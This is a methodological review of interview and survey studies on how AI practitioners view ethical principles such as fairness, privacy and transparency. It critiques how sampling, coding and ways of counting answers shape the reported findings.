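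A claim can also become broader each time it is retold. In a 2018 study of AI in the public sector by Veale and colleagues, one practitioner said that a system might affect how funds were distributed or lead a school to do something useless, and that it had its own risks, but that "no one is going to die because of it". In their findings, Pant and colleagues correctly describe this as one participant who considered physical harm more important than other kinds. In their discussion, however, they attribute to "AI practitioners" the view that only physical harm needs to be considered, and call it alarming, although the person they quote had acknowledged other risks. In their background section, they write that practitioners "generally believe" this.

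All six participants in the 2019 study by Vakkuri and colleagues said that ethics was useful in AI, but all six answered "No" when asked whether their development practices took ethics into account. Pant and colleagues conclude from the second answer that AI companies lack clear tools and methods. Perhaps they do, but the six may equally have lacked time, interest or a manager who cared, and we can't tell which from a "No".

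Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their synthesis inherits the limits of the original studies, including how the researchers recruited participants, who those participants were and who paid for the work. Reviewing more papers does not remove these limits if most of the papers share them. But a review can make its claims easy to check. Both teams cite a source for nearly every claim, so a reader can discover that a view attributed to practitioners in general came from one person talking about a school.

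## Interviews and the categories they produce

Most of the material in the two reviews comes from interviews. Each time, a researcher decided whom to approach, what to ask, how to transcribe and label the answers, and when to stop. Any of these decisions can add a category to the result or keep one out.

### From the first message to the last interview

There is no list of everyone who builds AI systems, so researchers can't draw a random sample. They write to people they know, search professional networks, and ask participants to suggest others. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on AI bias, Malone-Gawu (2025) searched LinkedIn for phrases such as "Responsible AI" and "Ethical AI", and interviewed nine professionals in October 2025. People who put those words on a profile have presumably thought about bias already, and some earn their living from it. The participants thought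 that technical corrections alone cannot make AI fair and that organisations put speed before ethical reflection. Perhaps most AI engineers would agree, but a search for "computer vision engineer" might have reached people who had never considered either point.

Most of these interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but follows up freely. The follow-ups matter a good deal, and software may soon influence them. For *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), researchers simulated an AI assistant that proposed follow-up questions under human oversight, and asked interviewers what ethical problems they saw in it.

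Malone-Gawu transcribed the interviews automatically, listened to every recording again to correct technical terms, and sent participants their transcripts to check. Having participants check transcripts catches errors, but it also lets them tidy up what they said.

Malone-Gawu began coding without fixed categories. Later rounds combined codes from participants' own words with codes from two theories chosen beforehand: intersectionality (how race, gender, class and other identities combine) and cognitive science. The same theories had informed the interview questions, so themes about social hierarchy and mental shortcuts were likely from the start.

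The decision to stop usually rests on saturation. Malone-Gawu judged that nothing new was emerging after the seventh interview and held two more to make sure. But people who come from the same search and from one another's referrals will start to repeat each other sooner than strangers would. (The dissertation's text gives nine participants and its table lists ten, so even the sample size is slightly uncertain.)

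### Asking teams what they need

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, held 35 interviews with people from 25 teams at 10 large companies to learn what would help commercial teams make their products fairer. They recruited interviewees by looking up news stories about biased products and writing to members of the teams responsible. They also emailed contacts at more than 30 companies, and asked everyone they contacted to pass the invitation on.

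The first six interviews were half-hour conversations with product managers. The interviewers left "fairness" undefined because they wanted to hear what the managers took it to mean. If a manager recalled no fairness problems, the interviewers asked whether some might exist undetected, or whether anything surprising had ever happened. Some managers then realised they had a relevant story. Without these follow-up questions, the interviewers would have recorded that these managers had no experience of the problem.

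The main round of interviews covered 29 people and went through each stage of development, from collecting data to repairing a fault. For each stage, the interviewers asked participants to describe a real episode and how their team had handled it. They then asked them to imagine returning to that episode with a magical oracle that could answer any question, hoping that people would not limit themselves to problems that already had a solution. One manager of a translation system wanted the oracle to supply a hundred more examples of a given error, because colleagues would then accept that it was serious. Finally, the interviewers asked how the team currently tried to answer the question they would put to the oracle.

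Holstein and colleagues coded about 25 hours of recordings inductively and arrived at six themes:

- **Collecting better data.** Most interviewees said their teams looked first to the training data when they wanted a fairer product, while academic research mostly treated the data as fixed and adjusted the algorithm.
- **Seeing past blind spots.** One developer struggled to repair a system that misidentified celebrities from some countries, because no one on the team knew what all of them looked like.
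- **Finding problems before customers do.** An engineer said a team learns of unfairness "if someone raises hell online".
- **Judging a whole product.** When an image search for "CEO" showed mostly white men, the team found that many users also objected to the company adjusting the results.
- **Choosing a remedy.** One team's system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional".
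- **Checking the people involved.** One team suspected that irrelevant things influenced the people who scored essays for its training data.

All six are needs, and most are needs for information or tools. This roughly fits the oracle question, since an oracle can supply an answer but not more staff or a manager who cares. But most interviewees said their organisations gave them little reward for work on fairness, which they often did on their own initiative. Holstein and colleagues reported this under the need for more proactive auditing. Researchers who had asked about obstacles might well have made it a separate category.

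The team then surveyed 267 practitioners, with answer options drawn from the interview themes. For each kind of support whose figures the team discusses, 52% to 71% of those asked rated it at least "very" useful. These ratings do little to separate urgent needs from things that would be nice to have, because respondents didn't have to give up anything in exchange for the support.

Holstein and colleagues admit that their recruitment probably attracted unusually motivated people. Practitioners who saw no point in the subject would also have had little to ask an oracle about, so the six themes are best read as obstacles that remain when someone is already trying.

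The interviews are also old. A review by Deng and colleagues cites a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues in which a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in the 2019 publication, although the samples differed. The review also describes recent studies of teams that look for possible bias while they are still defining the problem. Practitioners interviewed today might raise different questions.

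### Six people who said no

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) chose their framework for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* before the interviews. They took transparency, accountability and responsibility from the academic literature and treated predictability as part of transparency. They left out fairness, noting that the guidelines of the IEEE, an engineers' association, did not include it either. They interviewed six people at five companies in Finland, two at a software company and one each at a healthcare software firm, a supplier to process industries, a consultancy and a vehicle company.

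Since people understand "ethics" differently, the interviewers mostly avoided the word. They asked practical questions, such as whether someone could trace a development decision back to the person who made it. In the analysis, they separated concerns from actions and counted a concern as commitment only if an action followed. They compared concern without action to worrying about one's weight without changing diet or exercise.

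Two questions did use the word "ethics". As described earlier, all six respondents called ethics useful but said their development practices took no account of it. Yet the same people described keeping documentation, holding audits, studying their training data and cutting features to make a system more predictable. In the researchers' own framework, these are ways of putting ethical principles into practice. Vakkuri and colleagues, like Pant and colleagues after them, take the six answers to mean that the companies lacked clear tools for ethics. It seems at least as likely that the respondents didn't think of documentation and audits as ethics.

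The team summed up its results in ten numbered conclusions.

| No. | Conclusion about developers | Evidence in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They consider ethics important in principle but remote from their current work | The two direct questions; one respondent thought AI too undeveloped to need deep ethical thought |
| 2 | Regulation makes them deal with ethical issues and raises their awareness | One respondent, in healthcare |
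| 3 | They believe users know too little to benefit from technical details | Remarks about factory staff and other users |
| 4 | They rely on documentation and audits for transparency | Four of the five companies had taken steps to make development traceable |
| 5 | They have to accept some unpredictability in machine learning | All six were concerned about it |
| 6 | They think of harm mainly as physical harm or harm to humans | Some said a purely digital system had no direct potential for harm |
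| 7 | They ignore systemic, social and emotional effects | Such effects hardly came up |
| 8 | They feel more personally responsible where physical harm is possible | Mainly the healthcare respondent |
| 9 | They leave the main responsibility with the user | Respondents felt they had done what they could, and that a doctor, for example, must then decide |
| 10 | They treat responsibility as a matter of money, customers and law | Answers about contracts and delivering what the company had promised |

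The evidence for the second conclusion partly contradicts it. The healthcare respondent said the team thought about ethics "even less" because the rules were so strict. Regulation had ensured ethical practice in that company, but it apparently had not made the team more aware of ethics.

The finding that developers take a narrow view of harm is stated more strongly in the summary than in the running text. The running text combines the sixth and seventh conclusions into one, that developers "often" ignore systemic effects. The summary omits "often" and adds social and emotional effects to what developers ignore. The interview guide covered transparency, predictability, accountability and responsibility but not fairness, so an engineer who worried about a biased hiring tool had no obvious place to say so. The respondents may well have had a narrow view of harm, but the guide would have made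 it look narrower.

Taken together, the third and ninth conclusions are more troubling. The developers thought users could not make sense of a system's technical details, but expected them to judge when its advice was wrong. One respondent who wondered how to convey the system's uncertainty admitted they had not spoken to the end users.

### Eight principles as questions and as categories

Sanderson and colleagues went further in fixing their categories beforehand, using Australia's eight principles both to question participants and to sort the answers. Participants at CSIRO each picked three or four principles and explained how these came up in their work, how they dealt with them and what would help. The median interview lasted 37 minutes.

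| Principle | Interviews (of 21) | What participants found hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 | Verifying systems that change over time; clients who forget the assumptions behind a model |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 | Giving up some accuracy for a model they can explain; commercial secrecy |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 | Removing or blurring personal data without making the model less useful |
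| Accountability | 13 | Agreeing on whether the creator answers for what others do with a system |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 11 | Foreseeing how a technology will affect society |
| Fairness | 10 | Correcting unbalanced data without discarding variation that matters |
| Contestability | 8 | Explaining a result simply enough for anyone to dispute it; rerunning a project under different assumptions |
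| Human-centred values | 3 | Recognising values that nobody in a project had stated |

The right-hand column is the most valuable part of the study because it shows that the principles compete in ordinary work. One participant noted that finding out who was accountable for a failure may require information that project partners want to keep private. Another explained that developers of medical systems may have to restrict their data to one ethnic group to get a reliable model, which is hard to reconcile with fairness. Participants could describe these conflicts, which don't appear in a list of principles, because they had particular projects in mind.

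The middle column is weaker evidence. The counts add up to 99, or 4.7 principles per interview, which is only a little more than the three or four that the interviewers asked for. A participant who chose reliability, privacy and transparency had little room for contestability. The low counts therefore reflect the interview format as well as participants' priorities.

Sorting methods by principle also hides whether people adopted them out of concern for patients or for other reasons, such as speed. One participant described how software splits genetic data across several machines, so that no machine needs the whole genome. This protects privacy, and the researchers report it under privacy, but the participant said teams do it "not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient".

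Some worries didn't fit the list. Two participants were uneasy about contested applications such as facial recognition and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. One said that everyone has a "comfort line", and that it had nothing to do with privacy, fairness or the other issues on the list. Sanderson and colleagues reported this under wellbeing but put their advice on military and dual-use projects under human-centred values. Several interviewees pointed out that the principles give no guidance on where AI should not be used. That question came up only because the interviewers also asked what ethical factors the list left out, and the analysis still had no category for it.

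The researchers noticed where the list did not match their colleagues' thinking. Participants often treated transparency and explainability as the same thing and talked mostly about explainability. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that guidance for developers should separate transparency from explainability, privacy from security, and reliability from safety. Because their design was purely deductive, they could not replace the categories they criticised.

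### Dilemmas about AI agents

For *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human oversight. Each participant spent half an hour making decisions about three invented scenarios in ten parts, with the stakes changing from part to part.

In one scenario, an agent assigns jobs to field workers, and some workers get more than others. An engineer could even this out, but scheduling would become less efficient. Participants then learned in stages that customers used the agent's recommendations to decide on bonuses and promotions, that the pattern favoured men, younger workers and people without children, and that the affected workers had gone to the press. At each stage the interviewer asked whether the participant's answer had changed, and why. The other scenarios concerned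 a sales agent with pushy but legal tactics and a purchasing agent that favoured suppliers with lower emissions without the customer's knowledge.

Roberts and Zarrin took twelve values associated with responsible AI, including fairness, privacy and solidarity, from a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, and expected participants to reason from them. The interview script mentioned that the scenarios touched on twelve such values, but most participants very rarely relied on them and talked instead about the law, company policy and the business practices tied to their jobs. Roberts and Zarrin therefore analyzed how participants justified their decisions, and arrived at three categories.

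Customer-centred reasoning treats an AI system as a neutral tool that customers may use as they see fit within the law. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Design-centred reasoning resolves a dilemma by adding a safeguard, such as a setting, a feedback mechanism or a human who makes the final decision. Ethics-centred reasoning appeals openly to right and wrong. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said a product manager, whose answers fell into this category in eight of the ten parts.

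Most participants each favoured one kind of reasoning throughout. Technical staff tended to focus on safeguards, while some people in product and project roles focused on customers and others on ethics. With 11 participants, this is only weak evidence that a person's job affects how they reason.

The sorting may also be unreliable. Participant 3, an engineering manager, is the first example of design-centred reasoning, but the discussion of results describes the same person as consistently customer-focused. No second coder checked the categories. The report acknowledges that some answers could fit more than one category and recommends such a check for future work. It is also hard to tell when someone is reasoning from a value, since an engineer who insists that a human must approve every decision may care about accountability without using the word.

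### What the questions change

| Study | Participants | What the interviewers asked for | Where the categories came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 35, at 10 companies | Real episodes and questions for an oracle | The transcripts | Six groups of needs |
| Vakkuri and colleagues | 6, at 5 companies in Finland | Practical details of development, plus two questions about ethics | Academic literature | Ten conclusions about concerns and actions |
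| Sanderson and colleagues | 21, at one research agency | Experience with three or four chosen principles | A government's list | Difficulties under eight principles |
| Roberts and Zarrin | 11 who develop, market or sell agents | Decisions in invented dilemmas | The transcripts, after an expected list failed | Three kinds of reasoning |

The last two rows suggest that participants talk about principles when interviewers ask about them, but talk about what the law allows, what company policy requires and what their job is when asked for a decision. This is a reason to be cautious about using interviews that begin by presenting principles to learn how principles figure in daily work.

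The two groups differed in more than the questions they were asked, which muddies the comparison. One was made up of scientists at a public research agency, who have ethics committees and publication rules to think about, and the other of people who sell software to customers. The scenarios also partly prompted the talk of law and customers, because participants heard that the sales tactics were neither illegal nor fraudulent, and that a colleague thought the customer was in a better position to choose them. But the script had also introduced the interview as one about ethics and mentioned the twelve values, and most people still didn't use them.

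The Finnish interviews give the lesson some independent support because the same six people answered both kinds of question. They approved of ethics when asked about it directly, but said they didn't practise it. When asked how they worked, they talked about documentation, contracts, customers and regulations. These interviews took place six years before the dilemmas about agents, in another country and with no script about sales tactics.

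The order of questions therefore matters. An interviewer who wants both kinds of answer should probably ask about decisions and episodes first and show the list of principles last, since participants can't forget the list once they have read it.

### One word with several meanings

Even when people use the language of principles, they may not mean the same thing by it. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking, between October 2025 and February 2026. They sought variety, recruiting participants from law enforcement, commercial firms, research and survivor support. They first coded the transcripts closely, then compared cases using theories about institutions and professional values.

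Participants spoke of privacy, harm and accountability in all of these settings. One of them, N, worked on a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation, and assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, collects no internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another, E, investigates trafficking on the dark web and wants to link as much data as possible. For E, privacy meant protecting the data already in hand. Where exploitation takes place, E said, "they have no right to privacy". (The remark leaves open whether "they" are only the exploiters.)

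Do-Ngoc and Carmel formed four categories from what participants wanted to protect or find out, whereas an analyst with a fixed list would file both accounts under privacy. Some participants put the affected person's safety and control first, others the discovery of hidden crimes, and others the risk to a company. The fourth category covered concerns about whether the data represented the people and events they were supposed to. One person could draw on several categories. K, who built tools for police and border agencies, shared E's interest in useful results but considered identifying individuals a far riskier step and accepted limits on it for the sake of human rights.

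The study's handling of silence is more debatable. When asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, an investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that an investigator's professional outlook may not provide ready words for such a concern. That is possible, but someone who works with police data may also have had a view and thought it wiser not to share it. A single interview transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

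Four studies with different questions and categories all recorded developers placing responsibility for a technology outside their own role, usually with its users. In Finland in 2019, developers left the main responsibility with users. At CSIRO in 2021, one participant said that whether a system still works in ten years is beyond the developers' control and shouldn't concern them. The engineer who made the OneNote comparison thought responsibility lay with whoever uses the tool, and a technology developer in the trafficking study said it is always up to the person applying the technology to question the ethics of a use. Finding this attitude in four different studies is better evidence that it is real than a high count in any one of them, but doesn't show how many developers share it. Another CSIRO participant, for instance, said that creators are as responsible as the people who decide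 how to use their technology.

### Small samples and careful speakers

The usual objection to all these studies is that they are small. If 60% of all developers would say that their work takes no account of ethics, six developers picked at random would all say so about one time in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). So even if everyone in a random sample of six said this, a large minority of developers might still say that their work does take account of ethics.

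Interview researchers reply that they study the range of views and the reasons behind them, and leave it to others to measure how common each view is. Do-Ngoc and Carmel say explicitly that their varied sample helps them develop theory and does not represent wider groups. This is a good reply, because a single participant is enough to establish that privacy and accountability can conflict, and a survey would not have explained how.

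A claim to cover the range of practitioners' views depends partly on the number of interviews. The chance that *n* random interviews all miss a view held by a share *p* of practitioners is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a view that one practitioner in ten holds, the chance is 53% with six interviews, 31% with 11, 11% with 21 and about 2.5% with 35. Recruiting through contacts makes a miss more likely, because colleagues and friends tend to share opinions. Five of the 14 participants in the trafficking study came through referrals from other interviewees and six through the researchers' professional connections, though in a small field there may be no other way to recruit.

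Refusals narrow the range further. People whom Holstein and colleagues contacted often declined because they feared that their company's name would reach the press, that they would give away trade secrets, or that the researchers would use the material to attack the product. Those who accepted could review their quotations before publication, and the team printed only those it had permission to use. As a result, the quotations come from fewer kinds of product than the themes do. A later reviewer who codes the quotations sees only remarks that someone at the company was comfortable making public.

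Those who do take part may want to look good. Sanderson and colleagues interviewed staff of their own agency about principles that the government had endorsed. The interviewers had had no contact with participants beforehand, but few employees would dismiss fairness in that setting. Some participants in other studies were candid, however. Six people in Finland admitted that their work took no account of ethics, and E was blunt about privacy. Such candour seems more common when the question is about practice, or when the speaker sees nothing to be ashamed of, so flattering answers about principles deserve more suspicion than unflattering answers about work.

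Researchers who defend interviews as a way to find the range of views should not treat their samples as representative, but some do. Vakkuri and colleagues warn that they can't say whether their findings represent the industry, yet they write their conclusions as statements about "developers". Roberts and Zarrin advise companies to consider how the three kinds of reasoning are represented in their teams, based on 11 conversations. Sanderson and colleagues print percentages beside their counts, and report that privacy came up in 81% of interviews. This figure represents 17 people at one agency, who had all just read a list that included privacy.

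## Surveys that rank principles

Researchers who interview practitioners leave it to others to measure how common a view is, usually through a survey with a fixed list of principles. Respondents score each principle or pick a few, and the survey researchers use the totals to rank the principles by importance. The published rankings differ a good deal, and much of the variation comes from differences in the questionnaires and recruiting rather than in what practitioners believe.

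### From a list to an order

A researcher who ranks principles by survey has to decide which principles to list, how to define them, whom to ask, what kind of answers to allow, and how to combine the answers into one score per principle. In a rating survey, respondents score each principle separately, often from 1 to 5, and can give every principle the highest score. In a forced-choice survey, they can pick only a limited number of principles, so picking one leaves fewer picks for the others.

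The same people can produce different orders depending on whether a survey averages their ratings or asks them to rank the principles. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers rate privacy 5 and fairness 4, and the other 40 rate fairness 5 and privacy 1. Fairness has the higher average rating, 4.4 against 3.4, but privacy would come first in a ranking because 60 of the engineers prefer it.

| Way of counting | Privacy | Fairness | Comes first |
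|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.4 | 4.4 | Fairness |
| Share who gave it 4 or 5 | 60% | 100% | Fairness |
| Share who would pick it if allowed only one | 60% | 40% | Privacy |

A principle that nobody objects to ranks higher when respondents rate each principle separately, while one that many people put first ranks higher when they have to choose between principles. Neither ranking is wrong, but a headline such as "engineers put fairness first" would leave out which question the engineers answered.

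### What goes on the list

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, used one of the longest lists. They took 21 principles and 15 challenges from their own earlier literature review and asked respondents how much they agreed with each. Between September 2021 and April 2022 they collected 99 complete responses from 20 countries, using questionnaires in English and Chinese. The respondents were AI practitioners and a group the researchers call lawmakers, though the researchers give lawyers as their example and recruited through law forums.

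Transparency came first, with 77.8% agreeing, followed by accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%). People rated each principle separately, so each figure is only the share who agreed with that principle. The researchers incorrectly describe the 77.8% as the share who thought transparency the most significant principle.

The ranking changes somewhat when broken down by profession. In the places given below, tied principles share a place, so if four tie for third, the next is seventh.

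| Principle | Practitioners who agreed | Place among 21 | Lawmakers who agreed | Place among 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 52 | 1st | 25 | 1st |
| Sustainability | 45 | 2nd | 24 | Joint 2nd |
| Accountability | 44 | Joint 3rd | 24 | Joint 2nd |
| Privacy | 43 | Joint 7th | 23 | Joint 5th |
| Fairness | 39 | Joint 18th | 21 | Joint 12th |
| Explainability | 38 | 21st | 19 | 21st |

Both groups ranked transparency first and explainability last. The Australian list of eight principles treats "transparency and explainability" as one principle, so a survey using that list would have merged the first and last entries. Khan and colleagues also listed fairness separately from justice, and privacy separately from data security.

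Their own ranking puts fairness fifth for lawmakers and seventh for practitioners, because tied principles share a place and the next principle takes the place right after it. They suggest that practitioners rank fairness lower because practitioners know too little about how to interpret it technically. But by the printed group sizes, nearly the same share of each group agreed with the principle, 39 of 52 practitioners (75%) and 21 of 29 lawmakers (72%).

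Those group sizes are doubtful because they add up to 81 people, not 99. The two groups' 77 votes for transparency are exactly 77.8% of 99, so either none of the 18 missing people agreed with transparency or the group sizes are wrong. The second seems more likely. If the missing people were all practitioners, only 56% of practitioners agreed with fairness, and the lawmakers' lead on fairness would be large. The headline also has problems, because adding the two columns puts sustainability second and privacy joint sixth with beneficence and predictability. Only transparency's first place doesn't depend on how the votes are counted.

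Lack of ethical knowledge was the most widely recognised challenge (81.8%), ahead of missing legal frameworks (69.7%) and missing monitoring bodies (68.7%). Khan and colleagues then asked how severely seven of the challenges affect six of the principles, and the order changed. For both accountability and fairness, 82% rated "extra constraints", such as office politics and interruptions by management, as a major or catastrophic problem. For conflict in practice, the figure was 74% for privacy and 79% for both autonomy and explainability. By contrast, 52% thought that lack of ethical knowledge had at most a moderate effect on transparency. The most widely recognised challenge was therefore not the one considered most damaging.

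A list can also distort results by leaving out an option. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, asked 100 practitioners how they had become aware of AI ethics. The options, taken from the team's earlier literature review, included workplace rules, the news, personal interest and customer complaints, but not university. Two people typed "university" into the box for other answers, which the researchers took as a sign that very few universities teach the subject. But respondents rarely add an answer when they can tick several already listed, so the two responses are almost no evidence of how many universities teach it. A quarter of the respondents were 25 or younger, so quite possibly dozens would have ticked "university" if it had been listed.

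### Picking five and rating seven

The most careful of these surveys, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), used both methods on the same people. It recruited 743 people to represent the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. Removing everyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

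The researchers started from the principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in published guidelines, and tested the wording in four pilot studies. They changed "non-maleficence" to "safety" and "beneficence" to "social good" because people had trouble with the original terms. They dropped trust as too general and added performance, meaning useful, accurate and prompt results, because AI researchers often judge systems by it.

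In the first task, respondents picked the five most important of 12 values. Safety was picked by 76% of the US sample, and performance, privacy and accountability by more than 60% each. Because each respondent picked five values, the shares add up to 500%, an average of about 42% per value. Lists of ethical principles seldom include performance. If this survey had left it out, several hundred of the US sample's picks would have gone to other values, and some other value would have looked more popular.

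In the second task, respondents rated how important seven of the values were for a particular system that predicts disease, judges loan applicants, selects advertisements or recommends films. In the third, they said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

Practitioners and the public differed in each task, but not in the same way, which makes the study easy to misreport.

| Task | Practitioners compared with the US sample |
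|---|---|
| Pick five of 12 values | Picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, and safety and performance less often |
| Rate seven values for a given system | Rated privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency lower, with no clear difference on performance or autonomy |
| Choose between two values in conflict | No clear difference on any of the five pairs |

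The last two rows come from regressions, which compare the groups after allowing for gender, ethnicity, politics and other characteristics. In the text, Jakesch and colleagues say that practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness before performance. The regression points the same way, but the difference is small enough to be chance. (For crowdworkers, the text and the regression point in opposite directions on this pair, so that result is best left aside.)

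Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did but rated it lower. This is partly because their ratings fell further below the public's for accountability, transparency and privacy than for fairness. That doesn't fully explain the result, since the gap for safety was about the same as for fairness. Depending on the task cited, the paper can support the claim that practitioners care more about fairness than the public does or that they care less. It is more accurate to say that they ranked fairness higher among their priorities but attached somewhat less importance to nearly every value.

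Ratings also differed much more between systems than between groups. Respondents rated fairness much lower for film recommendations than for loans, and that gap was about three times as large as the one between practitioners and the public. If a survey asks about "AI" without naming a system, respondents may disagree about fairness only because one is imagining a film service and another a hospital.

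Later researchers have mostly had to read the practitioners' choices off a chart. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, did so in order to compare them with the answers of large language models. By their reading, practitioners' five most frequent picks were fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's five were the same except that performance replaced fairness. Four of the five top values are therefore common to both groups, which is easy to forget when the paper's headline is that their priorities differ. (Yamani and colleagues give the size of the US sample as 607 in their text, which is the number of crowdworkers. Their chart has the correct 516.)

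### Ticks, people and experts

The way researchers add up survey answers can change the result. Pant and colleagues gave respondents the eight Australian principles and asked which ones they were aware of. They report that "most AI practitioners (18.03%)" knew of privacy protection and security, which can't be right as it stands because 18% is not most.

People could tick several principles, but the percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the ticks. They all fit a total of 355 ticks, which makes it possible to work out how many people ticked each principle.

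| Answer | Reported share of ticks | People, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection and security | 18.03% | 64 |
| Reliability and safety | 14.93% | 53 |
| Human-centred values | 14.93% | 53 |
| Accountability | 12.68% | 45 |
| Fairness | 12.11% | 43 |
| Transparency and explainability | 11.83% | 42 |
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 8.17% | 29 |
| Contestability | 3.38% | 12 |
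| All of them | 3.38% | 12 |
| None | 0.56% | 2 |

So nearly two thirds of respondents knew of the privacy principle, and 12%, rather than 3.38%, said they knew all eight principles. If those twelve people ticked only "all", privacy rises to 76% and contestability to 24%. The order of the principles stays the same, but anyone who compared the 18% reported for privacy with the percentages in another survey would wrongly conclude that few practitioners had heard of it.

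People can also be aware of a principle without thinking it important, as when an engineer knows a privacy law well but resents it. The same respondents rated how hard each principle was to follow, and 27% found human-centred values very challenging, just ahead of privacy (26%), transparency (24%) and reliability (22%). Privacy also had the largest share of people (12%) who found it not at all challenging, perhaps because some of them never handle personal data. Human-centred values had rarely come up in Sanderson and colleagues' interviews, but 53 people ticked that principle in this survey, which takes much less thought than describing how it arises in one's work.

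Weighting matters most in the smallest of these studies, *Relevance of Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (Rothenberger, Fabian and Arunov, 2019), in which seven experts and 51 online respondents rated six guidelines from 1 to 5. The paper averages the two groups' means with equal weight, so each expert's rating counts about seven times as much as each online respondent's.

| Guideline | Experts (7) | Online respondents (51) | Combined, as published |
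|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 4.71 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Protection of data privacy | 4.43 | 4.37 | 4.40 |
| Transparency | 4.43 | 4.12 | 4.28 |
| Robustness | 4.14 | 4.35 | 4.25 |
| Bias should be minimised | 3.67 | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| An AI should have a purpose | 3.29 | 3.86 | 3.58 |

Responsibility comes first in the combined column because each expert counts for as much as seven online respondents. If all 58 people counted equally, privacy would come first, by 4.38 to 4.36. A later writer could therefore cite a column that ranks either principle first. Rothenberger and colleagues also say that responsibility mattered most to both groups, although the online respondents ranked it third.

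Pant and colleagues cite the study by Rothenberger and colleagues for responsibility, in a passage about the principles that AI practitioners know. But 51 of the study's 58 participants were a general audience reached through Facebook and LinkedIn, and that group ranked privacy first. Pant and colleagues also leave out the study's definition of responsibility, which is that an AI system's operator and user bear the blame for what it does. An engineer who gave that guideline a 5 may have meant that somebody else is to blame.

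### How much a sample can tell

If researchers draw respondents at random, they can estimate how far a percentage may be off by chance. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the 95% margin is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

When the proportion *p* is near one half, the margin of error is about 7 points with 175 respondents and 10 points with 99. It is about 8 points for the 140 practitioners whom Jakesch and colleagues kept, and about 4 for the 516 people in their US sample. The margin for comparing those two groups is about 9 points (the square root of 8.3² + 4.3²), because chance affects both. For the 52 practitioners in Khan and colleagues' breakdown, the margin is about 14 points.

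Comparing two principles rated by the same people requires a different test, but the conclusion is similar. In the headline figures from Khan and colleagues, accountability ranks second with 71 people and privacy third with 69. Suppose that only two respondents treated the two principles differently, and that both favoured accountability. If each was equally likely to favour either principle, they would both favour the same one half the time, producing a gap of two by chance. The order of second and third place is therefore weak evidence that accountability has more support than privacy.

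Surveys of practitioners seldom use random samples. Khan and colleagues recruited through industry contacts and social media. Jakesch and colleagues found 156 of their 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company. Of Pant and colleagues' 100 respondents, 83 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 71 had two years' experience or less.

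Self-selection can easily bias a survey's results by more than the margin of error. Suppose 40% of all practitioners would put fairness among their top five principles, and they are twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey about responsible AI. Their expected share of the sample is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, which is 17 points too high. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would not reduce this bias.

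Recruitment may have affected how practitioners in the US study ranked fairness. About 52% of them described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the US sample, and liberal-leaning people in general picked fairness more often. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that this political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public in how they valued fairness. US practitioners may well lean liberal as a group, but those who answered a call on Twitter may lean further, and the survey can't separate the effect of the profession from that of recruitment.

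Survey results also depend on the respondents' jobs. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, including managers, developers, testers and security staff. Product managers, requirements analysts and researchers were generally more familiar with the principles. Testers and security or privacy staff were less familiar with most of them, apart from data protection and privacy. A survey with many testers would therefore find that privacy is well known and the other principles less so. The researchers recruited largely through Prolific, which let them filter people by industry but not by job.

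People may also differ in whether they feel able to act on a concern. In a study of software developers by Olson and colleagues (2025), cited by Baldwin and colleagues, people from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often, but a quarter of them did not feel empowered to intervene. A ranking of principles would show their concern but not whether they felt able to act on it.

The surveys that Deng and colleagues reviewed had an average sample size of 201, but a few samples as large as 1,000 raised that average, so the typical survey was probably much smaller.

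### The rankings side by side

| Survey and respondents | What they did | Privacy | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenberger and colleagues, 7 experts | Rated six guidelines | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd | 5th |
| The same, 51 online respondents | Rated six guidelines | 1st | 4th | 5th |
| Khan and colleagues, 52 practitioners | Agreed or disagreed with 21 principles | Joint 7th | 1st | Joint 18th |
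| Jakesch and colleagues, 140 practitioners | Picked five of 12 values | In the top five | In the top five | In the top five |
| The same, 516 members of the US public | Picked five of 12 values | In the top five | In the top five | Outside it |
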